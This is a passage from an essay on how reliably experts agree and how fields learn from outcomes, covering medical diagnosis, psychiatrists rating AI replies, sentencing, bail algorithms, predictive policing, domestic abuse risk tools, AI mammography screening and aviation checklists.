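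Experts agree more in diabetic eye screening. The grades are ordered, so Krause and colleagues used a weighted version of kappa that penalizes a disagreement by the square of its distance. Confusing neighboring grades counts as 1, and confusing the two ends of the five-step scale counts as 16. The three specialists' first grades scored between about 0.8 and 0.9 against the grades they later agreed on together. This comparison favors high scores because each specialist helped set the final grades and the weighting penalizes near misses only lightly. Still, a condition that experts rarely misjudge by more than one grade is a better candidate for delegation than one where they can't say which side of a treatment boundary a patient is on. The difficult part of eye screening is the boundary between mild and moderate disease, where one grade can decide whether a patient sees a specialist.

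### Diagnoses that no test can confirm

In the sepsis survey, the physicians' agreement when choosing among five diagnoses had a kappa of 0.29. Without the plain case of septic shock, kappa falls to 0.11, close to the agreement expected by chance. When physicians rejected severe sepsis and explained why, about half thought the patient was infected but no organ was failing badly enough. Another 22% accepted both the infection and the organ failure but doubted that the infection had caused the failure. The physicians nonetheless felt at least somewhat confident about 93% of their diagnoses.

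Psychiatrists have worried about agreement for longer than experts in most fields. The American Psychiatric Association tested the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, at 11 academic centers before publishing it. Two randomly assigned clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing earlier diagnoses (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*). The interviews took place four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*, so patients had some time to change or to tell their story differently.

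The trials enrolled enough patients to measure agreement on 23 diagnoses. Kappa was 0.60 or higher for five of them, between 0.40 and 0.59 for nine, and below 0.40 for the other nine. Clinicians agreed fairly well about post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67) and about major neurocognitive disorder, the category that includes dementia (0.78). They agreed poorly about major depression (0.28), even though its definition hadn't changed from the previous edition. Agreement also varied by place. The kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 at a center in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston.

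Clinicians may disagree about depression partly because of how they record diagnoses. Regier and colleagues point out that many patients met the criteria for several disorders at once. If one clinician records stress disorder, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, while another decides that the stress disorder accounts for everything and records only that, they agree on one diagnosis and disagree on three, even though they may have seen the patient in the same way. The researchers also warn that doctors could agree perfectly about who has a fever and still be grouping several diseases together.

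In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries, which removed differences between interviews as a source of disagreement. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Two doctors given the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle many raters who each see only a few cases. Alpha was 0.48, and the kappa formula gives the same value: (0.549 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131). The study detected no better agreement among doctors with more than 15 years of experience than among beginners.

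The doctors mostly agreed on the plain cases here too. About 94% recognized bipolar disorder in one patient, and 92% recognized obsessive-compulsive disorder in another. But in a case written to meet the definition of schizophrenia, 41% diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and only 37% schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think the doctors focused on the patient's conspicuous obsessions and neglected the psychotic symptoms. The doctors were using the World Health Organization's ICD-10, which ranks disorders so that the higher one takes precedence in such a case. That rule would have settled the diagnosis, but many of the doctors didn't apply it. Nobody had told them to, and they may not apply it at work either.

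These findings only partly support Shanteau's prediction that experts agree more about stable objects than about human behavior. Tissue on a slide is very stable, yet specialists had a kappa of 0.22 on hard slides, well below the figure for diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder. The comparison isn't quite fair, because El Sheikh and colleagues chose slides that had already caused trouble. Hart's distinction between core and fringe fits the findings better. Experts agree much more about invasive cancer than about atypia, though both are judged from tissue, and much more about dementia than about depression, though both are matters of how a person thinks and behaves.

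### Psychiatrists rating AI replies

Companies that train or test AI for mental health often rely on a few experts to score its answers. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such scores are dependable. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how ill the person was and how openly they described it, and had four AI models reply to each message. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practicing with the rating scales and discussing their differences. Each then independently scored all 360 replies on eight five-point scales, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

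Agreement was poor on every scale, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) below the usual minimum of 0.40. They ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly a reply stated the limits of what an AI can do) to 0.295 for active listening. The two harm scales had ICCs of 0.161 and 0.186.

These low figures have more than one cause. The psychiatrists' average scores lay between about 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, so the replies may simply have been similar in quality, which lowers the ICC. But similar replies can't explain the results for boundaries. The paper calls the psychiatrists A, B and C. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it told the user outright that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional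 help.

One large disagreement arose from a single question that the rating scale had left open. A better scale could have settled that question, but writing it would have meant choosing between A and C.

Jafari and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help or would close the chat. C cared most about the user's culture and circumstances, which the AI couldn't know. This account is plausible, but the study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't distinguish a school of thought from a personal habit. The interviews also came after the ratings, and people tend to find principles behind what they have already done. Testing the idea properly would take several psychiatrists from each school.

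The paper's account of C's harm scores is also confusing. It describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later presents C's high harm scores, which averaged above 4.7, as a sign that C found the replies especially dangerous. If 5 was the best score, C thought the replies were nearly harmless.

The study claims that experts disagreed most where the stakes were highest. The researchers measured how far the three scores for a reply typically lay from their average. The figure was 0.602 of a point for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 for replies about attention-deficit disorder. The gap between suicide and attention-deficit disorder is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, and messages from moderately ill users produced slightly less disagreement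 than those from mildly ill ones. The safer conclusion is that high stakes didn't make the psychiatrists agree, which is still troubling because a company might assume that doctors would at least agree about suicide.

The usual remedy for disagreement is to average the ratings, and it works in a narrow statistical sense. If a single rater has an ICC of *r*, the average of *k* raters has an ICC of

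*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Across all the scales, the reliability of a single rater's scores (*r*) was 0.269, so the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.525, and the average of eleven would have a reliability of 0.80. A different group of eleven psychiatrists would then produce much the same averages. But averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which neither would defend, and an AI system trained on that score would learn a standard that nobody had chosen. B told the interviewers that there is no objective test for a good response. Jafari and colleagues suggest recording each expert's outlook along with the score and treating strong disagreement as a reason for escalation.

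### Judges

In the early 1970s, American federal judges could choose almost any sentence below a high maximum. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge (1974) sent 20 files from real cases to 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont and asked what sentence they would impose. The judges all had the same file for each case, but they never met the defendants. In 16 of the 20 cases, they disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison. For one man convicted of extortion, the proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

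*Noise*, by Kahneman and his coauthors, reanalyzes a 1981 survey in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary defendants. The average sentence was seven years. Differences in the judges' general harshness (level noise) had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, and so did differences in how they ranked the defendants (pattern noise). Because variances add, the total standard deviation was √(2.4² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 years. Correcting every judge for general harshness would therefore remove only half the variance. Each judge saw each case once, so some of the pattern noise may be occasion noise, which is variation in the same judge's decisions from one occasion to another. Findings of such disagreement among judges helped persuade Congress to create sentencing guidelines.

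In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared the rates at which US officials granted asylum, using records that included about 140,000 decisions by immigration judges. They compared judges in the same court who heard applicants from the same country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

No two judges decided the same case, so comparing them means assuming they received similar applicants. That is reasonable for judges with many cases, because courts generally assigned cases without looking at their merits. Under this assumption, the two Miami judges would have disagreed about at least 83% of the Colombian applicants if they had heard the same ones. The method can miss disagreement altogether, because two judges who each grant half of their cases look identical in the records even if they would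 grant asylum to entirely different people.

### Police use of force

There is little evidence on policing. Nobody seems to have published a study comparable in scale to the one on breast biopsies. In such a study, a large group of officers or instructors would watch videos of real incidents and decide separately whether the force was reasonable, and the researchers would report a kappa. The conflicting reviews in Seattle are no substitute, because a difference in totals is weak evidence of how two trained people would judge the same incident.

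The best-known study, *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* by Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman (2009), used members of the public rather than experts. They watched a recording from *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a Supreme Court case about a car chase that ended when an officer rammed the fleeing driver's car and left him paralyzed. Eight of the nine justices, who had also watched the recording, thought that no reasonable jury could side with the driver. Of the 1,350 Americans in the study, about three-quarters agreed with the Court that deadly force was justified. At that rate, two viewers picked at random would give the same answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if each answered by tossing a coin.

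Black viewers, people with lower incomes, and people with liberal or egalitarian views were more likely to disagree with the Court. Viewers who disagreed with the Court also differed from the majority over what the recording showed, including how much danger the driver had posed to other people. Their values seem to have affected what they took the facts to be, which complicates the idea that people first agree on the facts and then argue about values. The study used only one video, though, and the viewers weren't police officers. Trained officers might agree more, or might agree with one another but not with the public.

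### Error, missing information and principle

A kappa of 0.3 can arise because experts make mistakes, guess differently about what they don't know, or want different things. Anyone deciding whether to delegate the work needs to find out which, because a remedy for one can make another worse.

Mistakes are the easiest cause of disagreement to detect. Experts who contradict themselves when they see the same case again, as the pathologists did with atypia, can't be defending a principle. Courts have taken an interest in this kind of repeat test for forensic examiners. Second readings, clearer definitions and averaging over several experts all help reduce mistakes, and an AI system that always gives the same answer to the same slide might too, if the answer is good. But clearer definitions can also reduce accuracy. When Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gave AI models more detailed instructions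 for sorting rules by whether a fixed check could settle them, the models agreed more with one another but were less often right.

When experts disagree because they lack information, it is better to ask another question, order a test or wait than to average their guesses, which only produces a more stable guess. The psychiatrists who rated AI replies didn't know the user's age or who else was in the user's life, and B remarked that each of them might be imagining a different person. In the DSM-5 trials, clinicians had a single interview. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, notes that the trials didn't test what a clinician learns by seeing the same patient again as an illness develops. An AI system that does this work should also be able to ask, order a test, wait or escalate the case. A system trained only on final diagnoses would learn to guess as the experts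 do.

Experts probably differ on principle if they have the same facts, understand the same definitions, give the same answers when asked again, and still disagree after discussion. None of the studies above checked all four conditions. Jafari and colleagues came close, but each psychiatrist rated each reply only once. Where the conditions hold, more training and more raters won't bring agreement, and pressing people to agree may only silence dissenters. Someone with authority has to make the choice openly. For the boundaries scale, a hospital or regulator would decide whether a chatbot must tell users that it is an AI. Psychiatrists could still dispute the decision, but anyone could check whether a reply complied.

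## Studies of whether a field learns from its results

When experts share a mistake, often the only way to find out is to see what happened after they decided. Some decisions give much more of this feedback, which Kahneman and Klein made a condition of skill, than others do. Four questions bring out the differences:

- Does anyone observe the result?
- How soon do they observe it?
- Do they observe it for every case, or only for cases decided one way?
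- Is the result independent of the decision, or does the decision change what happens or what goes on record?

| | Observed? | How soon? | For all cases? | Independent of the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flight | Yes, by instruments and crew | Minutes to days | Nearly all, if the airline monitors flight data | Mostly |
| A mammogram | Yes, if someone tracks later cancers | Up to two years | Yes, by biopsy or by waiting | Mostly, though treatment hides what a tumor would have done |
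| A bail decision | Yes, as missed court dates and new arrests | Weeks to months | Only for released defendants | No, because jail prevents the outcome |
| A police patrol | Only crimes that someone records | Often the same day | Mostly where police go | No, because patrols create records |

### Aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew took an approach clearance to mean they could descend at once. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a reliable way to warn TWA's.

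Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report their mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove the names, send warnings to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and publish selected reports for other crews to read. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. People are probably also more willing to report because NASA can't suspend their licenses.

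People choose whether to report, so nobody can work out from the reports how often a mistake happens. Flight-data monitoring is better for measuring this. A recorder on the aircraft saves hundreds of measurements throughout each flight, and software picks out events such as hard landings and approaches that were too fast. At many US airlines, only a "gatekeeper", usually a pilot from the union, can find out who was flying and call the crew to ask what happened. Trainers use the patterns to plan simulator sessions. Airlines also pool data through an FAA program, so if crews from several airlines keep getting ground-proximity warnings on the same approach, the FAA can look at the route instead of blaming the pilots.

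The two sources complement each other, since the recorder shows that an approach was unstable and a report may explain why. Pilots still get little feedback on some decisions. A captain who diverts around a storm doesn't learn whether the direct route would have been safe.

### Breast screening with AI

When radiologists disagree about a scan, a later diagnosis can show who was right. Researchers in Sweden used later diagnoses to test AI in the MASAI trial, where they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports what happened to these women.

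In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, but at least one radiologist still read every scan.

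The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the method narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

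Radiologists using AI found clearly more cancers at the screening itself, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This raised the sensitivity of screening, the share of cancers that it catches:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the readers correctly flagged, was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%, with AI and about 74% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

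The same figures leave open whether finding more cancers benefits women. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but lowered interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have become apparent within two years. Some would have grown and been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The European position paper argues that finding the extra cancers is probably beneficial, because most were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would provide better evidence, since the AI group should then have fewer cancers left to find.

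An interval cancer isn't always a radiologist's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of cases and nothing abnormal in the rest. Counting every interval cancer as a miss would teach a radiologist or an AI system to see signs that weren't there. MASAI's researchers didn't have to decide whether a radiologist had missed any particular cancer, because random assignment let them compare whole groups.

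A drawback of waiting for outcomes is that the software can change in the meantime. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, and by the time the results came out the maker had version 2.1. On Norwegian scans, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that buys the newer version has to assume that the trial's results apply to it.

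### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

A judge deciding on bail has to predict what a defendant will do if released. Courts record missed hearings and new arrests, so this looks like ideal material for an algorithm. The difficulty is selective labels, meaning that anyone who studies the records sees an outcome only for cases decided one way. It arises in steps:

1. The judge releases some defendants and jails others.
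2. Those released either come back to court or don't. Those in jail can't miss a hearing, so nobody learns what they would have done.
3. A developer trains an algorithm on the released defendants and uses it on everyone.
4. The judge may have acted on something that isn't in the file. Suppose she releases young men whose families come to court and jails those whose families don't. The file shows only age, so the algorithm learns that young men are safe to release.

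Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got around this using records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Some judges released many more defendants than others, although their shift schedules gave them similar people to judge. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the lenient judges, whose releases had revealed the most outcomes.

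Suppose lenient and strict judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judges release 800, of whom 112 miss court. The researchers then have the algorithm choose 100 of the lenient judges' 900 to jail. Because the lenient judges released all 900, the researchers know which of them missed court and don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. If 40 of those 100 missed court, then 95 of the remaining 800 did, 17 fewer than among the 800 the strict judges released.

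Comparisons of this kind favored the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a citywide policy and estimated that an algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. These larger figures do require guessing the outcomes of jailed defendants from those of similar people whom judges had released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* tests how much the results depend on that guess, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in such outcomes rests on assumptions nobody can verify.

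The leniency method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the usual statistical corrections need every kind of case to have some chance of revealing its outcome. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, or the law denies them bail, there is no outcome to learn from, however many records the court keeps.

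The algorithm also predicted only whether defendants would miss hearings. That was a fair measure in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return. Judges elsewhere must also weigh danger to the public. Jail may also change what people do later, for instance by making them lose a job. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that many arguments for and against cash bail concern this effect on the individual, which a prediction of who will miss court doesn't measure.

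### Verdicts and sentences

Later events can contradict the prediction behind a bail decision. A criminal verdict is harder to check this way because it concerns the past, and specifically whether the prosecution proved its case. If a man confesses the day after his acquittal, the jury may still have been right, because the evidence it heard left a reasonable doubt. Appeal courts correct some verdicts, but they mostly look for legal errors, and their rulings are themselves judgments by lawyers.

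DNA occasionally shows who committed a crime, independently of the court's verdict, if someone kept the right evidence. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death*, estimated that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. This estimate was possible because lawyers and courts review death sentences with exceptional care. Burglary convictions rarely get such scrutiny, so the rate of false convictions for burglary is unknown.

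Reoffending is the obvious result to count for criminal sentences, but it measures success at only one of their purposes. If a fraudster serves ten years and never offends again, that doesn't show that he deserved ten years, or that two wouldn't have been enough. A system could predict reoffending very accurately without helping a judge decide how much punishment a crime calls for.

### Police patrols

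Patrols produce plenty of prompt feedback, but that feedback depends partly on where the police patrol. In a hypothetical city, two districts have the same amount of drug dealing. The city has 100 patrol shifts a month, and each shift results in one recorded offense wherever it goes. Because of where patrols happened to go last month, district A starts with 60 recorded offenses and district B with 40. Each month the department sends 80 shifts to the district with more recorded offenses and 20 to the other.

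| | Total records, A | Total records, B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 month | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| After 2 months | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| After 3 months | 300 | 100 | 75% |

A's share of recorded offenses climbs toward 80%, its share of the patrols. Even if B were the worse district, with 1.5 offenses recorded on every shift, it would add only 30 a month while A added 80, so the records would still show more offenses in A. A milder rule, sending patrols in proportion to past records, would keep A at 60% when the districts are equal, so last month's chance difference would persist indefinitely.

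In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect in Oakland, California. They ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, on the city's police records of drug crime, and compared its targets with estimates of drug use from a national survey. The estimates showed drug use across most of the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to a few neighborhoods with many Black and low-income residents. Black people would have been exposed to the extra policing at about twice the rate of white people. When Lum and Isaac simulated officers finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it predicted crime in those places with increasing confidence. This was a simulation, and the survey measured drug use, which is an imperfect guide to where dealing happens, though police records are hardly better.

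In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) proved that such a loop can keep reinforcing itself. In their model, an urn holds balls of two colors, one for each of two districts. The department draws a ball at random, patrols the matching district, and adds another ball of that color if officers find a crime. Almost all patrols eventually go to one district, even if the districts' real crime rates differ only slightly. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by giving a discovered crime less weight the more likely police were to be there. Residents' reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. This suggests the problem is worse for drug offenses, which officers mostly find themselves, than for burglaries, which victims usually report.

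### Predicting domestic abuse

British police have also tried to predict harm to particular people. Since 2009, most forces have used a form called DASH when they attend a domestic abuse incident. The officer asks the victim 27 questions and grades the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. A high grade leads to a meeting where several agencies plan how to protect the victim.

Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, compared these grades with later recorded harm. They selected 41,570 first recorded incidents between partners or former partners from about 350,000 incidents in one large police force, and looked for a charge of serious violent or sexual crime against the same victim within a year. At the rates they found, about 560 victims in 10,000 such cases would have serious harm recorded in that year. Officers would have graded about 32 of those 560 as high risk,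 along with about 330 victims with no such harm recorded.

The AUC, the chance that a grade ranks a randomly chosen victim who was later harmed above one who wasn't, was 0.544, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. A statistical model using the same answers reached only 0.596, so the officers' judgment was only part of the reason for the low score.

An officer's correct prediction of danger could look wrong if it prompted help that prevented the harm. Turner and colleagues argued that this can't explain the poor results, because officers had graded so few cases as high risk. Harm that police never heard about is a harder problem. A victim whose partner controls her phone and money may be the least likely to call again, and if she doesn't, her case is counted as one that ended well.

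The force already had some of the missing feedback in its own files. Police records contradicted 52% of the forms that listed the abuser as having no criminal history. In follow-up work, Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, found that the DASH answers barely improved a model's predictions.

A more favorable study came from a Welsh force that had trained its officers and set up a desk to give them background information during calls. Caulfield, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment*, looked at 62 offenders who went on to commit a deadly or potentially deadly offense. They found an AUC of 0.67, but officers had graded only 16 of the 62 as high risk. The comparison group had no further recorded abuse, which left out the in-between cases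 and made the two groups easier to tell apart. Another 79 offenders who committed deadly or potentially deadly offenses had no earlier assessment, so a better form could not have flagged them.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has since developed DARA, a replacement tool for frontline officers to use. It has 18 questions and puts more emphasis on coercive control, a pattern of behavior that restricts a partner's freedom. The College's announcement, *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour*, gives as its main evidence that the share of officers choosing the same grade as a specialist rose by 38% in one pilot and 25% in another. This greater agreement would mean fewer missed victims only if the specialists predict harm better than the officers did, and the announcement gives no figures on later harm.

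Police forces are adopting DARA anyway. Louisa Rolfe, who leads on domestic abuse for the police chiefs' council, told a House of Lords committee in March 2026 that 21 forces were using DARA and 40 of the 43 soon would be, while specialists would keep using DASH (Domestic Abuse Act 2021 Committee, *Domestic Abuse Act post-legislative scrutiny*, 2026). The UK government has promised to review and improve police risk assessments for violence against women and girls. NPCC's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025) gives the College's view that existing AI models can't yet replace the officer's interview.

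Rolfe also told the committee that coercive control had featured in every intimate partner killing the police had researched. That is a good reason to ask about it, but measuring how strongly it predicts a killing also requires counting how often it appears in cases where nobody dies. Official reviews of domestic abuse deaths have the same limitation, because they start from the deaths. These reviews are the field's closest equivalent to air-accident investigations, but their lessons are not passed on as well. In the Home Office's *Government response to the 'learning from loss' report* (2026), ministers accept that agencies need to share and carry out the reviews' recommendations more promptly, and commit to funding a digital platform to track them.

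### Using agreement where outcomes mislead

If the recorded outcome is a poor guide, an algorithm could learn partly from experts. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed a way to do this for child-abuse hotlines, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. Existing algorithms predict whether the child will end up in foster care. But a child in danger may need help other than foster care, and the social worker's visit may itself reduce the danger. Also, nobody learns what an investigation would have found in the reports that call workers screen out.

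The hotline's records hold only one decision per call, so De-Arteaga and colleagues infer agreement indirectly:

1. They train a model to predict what the call workers decided.
2. For each confident prediction, they estimate how much it would change if the model gave more or less weight to each worker's past decisions.
3. If the prediction rests on many workers, they treat the workers as consistent about that kind of call. If it rests on one or two, they don't.
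4. They train a second model, using the workers' decision as the correct answer where the workers are consistent and the recorded outcome everywhere else.

If almost every worker orders a visit when a caller describes a toddler alone with a parent who is using drugs, the second model learns to flag such calls even when few of those children enter foster care. In tests on hotline data, the method made the algorithm's flags more precise for such high-risk cases, which the foster-care outcome did not capture.

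The method assumes that consistent experts are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say the data alone can't confirm this. Call workers might all mistake poverty for neglect, or they might agree because a manager told them to send every call of a certain kind to a social worker. The researchers suggest checking whether the inferred labels are distributed unevenly across demographic groups, which can signal a problem but can't show which labels are wrong.

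The method would be a poor choice for the DASH grades. Officers graded about three-quarters of the partner cases as standard risk, including two-thirds of those in which the victim later came to serious harm. Where officers consistently graded a kind of case as standard risk, the method could replace the record of that harm with their shared opinion that there was little to worry about.

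## Studies of checklists and written protocols

British police used DASH, a written protocol, for years although its grades barely predicted harm. Airline pilots have followed written procedures for much longer and with far better results, partly because most items on their checklists concern switches and controls whose correct settings nobody disputes.

### Checklists in the cockpit

On October 30, 1935, the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, pitched up, stalled at about 300 feet and crashed. Two of the five men aboard died of their injuries. Investigators blamed a locked elevator, the surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935). On earlier aircraft, crews had locked the control surfaces with a piece of wood and a red streamer that anyone could see.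 The Model 299 had internal pins that a pilot released from the cockpit. A survivor recalled that neither he nor the pilot had released them, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*. The investigators were less sure and thought it possible that the pilot had pressed the release only partway or that the mechanism had failed.

The Army Air Corps responded by writing checklists for takeoff, flight and landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) traces similar lists back to at least 1915, but pilots had mostly been expected to learn them by heart. Pilots already knew to check that the controls moved before taking off, and ordinarily did. The new lists reminded them to do so on an aircraft that no longer had a red streamer.

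Most airlines came to use a method called challenge and response. The pilots first set the controls from memory. One then reads out each checklist item, and the other looks at the control and states its setting. This gives them two chances to catch a mistake, because the list covers what they forgot and each pilot can notice what the other overlooked.

In *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), Degani and Wiener describe watching 42 crews on 72 flights at a major US airline. Some pilots took out the card at night but didn't turn on a light to read it. Some replied before looking at the control, and others ran several items together. Replying before looking may have contributed to the crash of Delta Flight 1141, which took off from Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988 without its flaps extended. The cockpit recorder captured the correct challenge and reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", less than a second apart.

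Some of the trouble came from how airlines designed the lists. On some aircraft, crews had to complete 76 items before starting the engines. At one airline, the list included a fuel check, but crews in Denver usually finished the list before the plane was fueled. One crew there put off the check, forgot it, and discovered about ten minutes after takeoff that nobody had fueled the plane.

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, counted how often crews deviate from procedure, which Degani and Wiener hadn't tried to estimate. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights and recorded 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists. But each flight offers a great many opportunities for error. One airline's checklists had 197 items, each of which a crew could get wrong in several ways, so the error rate was probably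 well under 1% per opportunity.

More worryingly, the crews corrected or discussed only 18% of the deviations. Captains caught their colleagues' deviations more than twice as often as first officers did, perhaps because correcting a superior is awkward. In the 31 flights examined for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect, while 9% left the aircraft in an undesired state such as the wrong speed or height. In rare cases, nobody catches a serious lapse. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) examined 27 major US accidents attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew had forgotten a critical task and the checklist hadn't revealed the omission.

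Berman could count deviations because each airline's manual specified what the crew should have done. An observer at 60 bail hearings would have no such manual and would have to judge each decision. Written procedures make work easier to check in this way, but Dismukes and Berman avoided the word "error" because some of the deviations may have been appropriate. They had only one observer per flight, so they couldn't measure whether a second would have recorded the same things.

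### When the checklist doesn't fit

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese at about 2,750 feet, less than two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The first officer quickly found the airline's checklist for a double engine failure. The checklist was designed for high altitude, where a crew would normally have time to work through its three long parts. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* describes how the crew completed nine of the 15 steps in the first part and never reached the other two parts, which included the instructions for landing on water.

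The crew had to decide which parts of the procedure still made sense. The pilots would have had to dive to reach the 300 knots that the checklist required for restarting the engines, and they were too low. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity and air, well before the step that called for it. He judged that he couldn't reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The airline had a separate checklist for landing on water, but it was written for a plane with one engine still running.

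*Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, credits the crew's decisions with helping people survive. The NTSB found that the crew had followed the airline's procedures by choosing the most applicable checklist available, but would have been more likely to finish one written for low altitude. It recommended that regulators require manufacturers to write such a checklist, and did not conclude that pilots should rely less on checklists.

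Klein is wary of checklists in ambiguous situations and could cite the captain's judgment in support. Kahneman, who thinks people need checklists most when events are hard to predict, could point to the lack of a low-altitude checklist. The accident doesn't show which of them is right, because nobody knows how the same crew would have done with a better checklist or with none.

A checklist specifies which steps to take, in what order, and how to confirm them. People must still decide which list applies, when to begin, whether each condition is met, and what to do if a step is impossible. An AI system that carried out every step correctly could still fail at these decisions. An AI flying an aircraft in a situation like Flight 1549's would need to recognize that its procedure was written for a different emergency, and it would have no time to refer the decision to someone on the ground.

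### Surgery in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which a team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are easy to verify. A nurse can count the sponges, and anyone can see whether the surgical site is marked. Other items require only a conversation. The surgeon must review "critical and unexpected steps", for example, but the team has to work out what those are. An auditor with a recording would find it much easier to confirm that this conversation took place than to confirm that the surgeon mentioned the right dangers.

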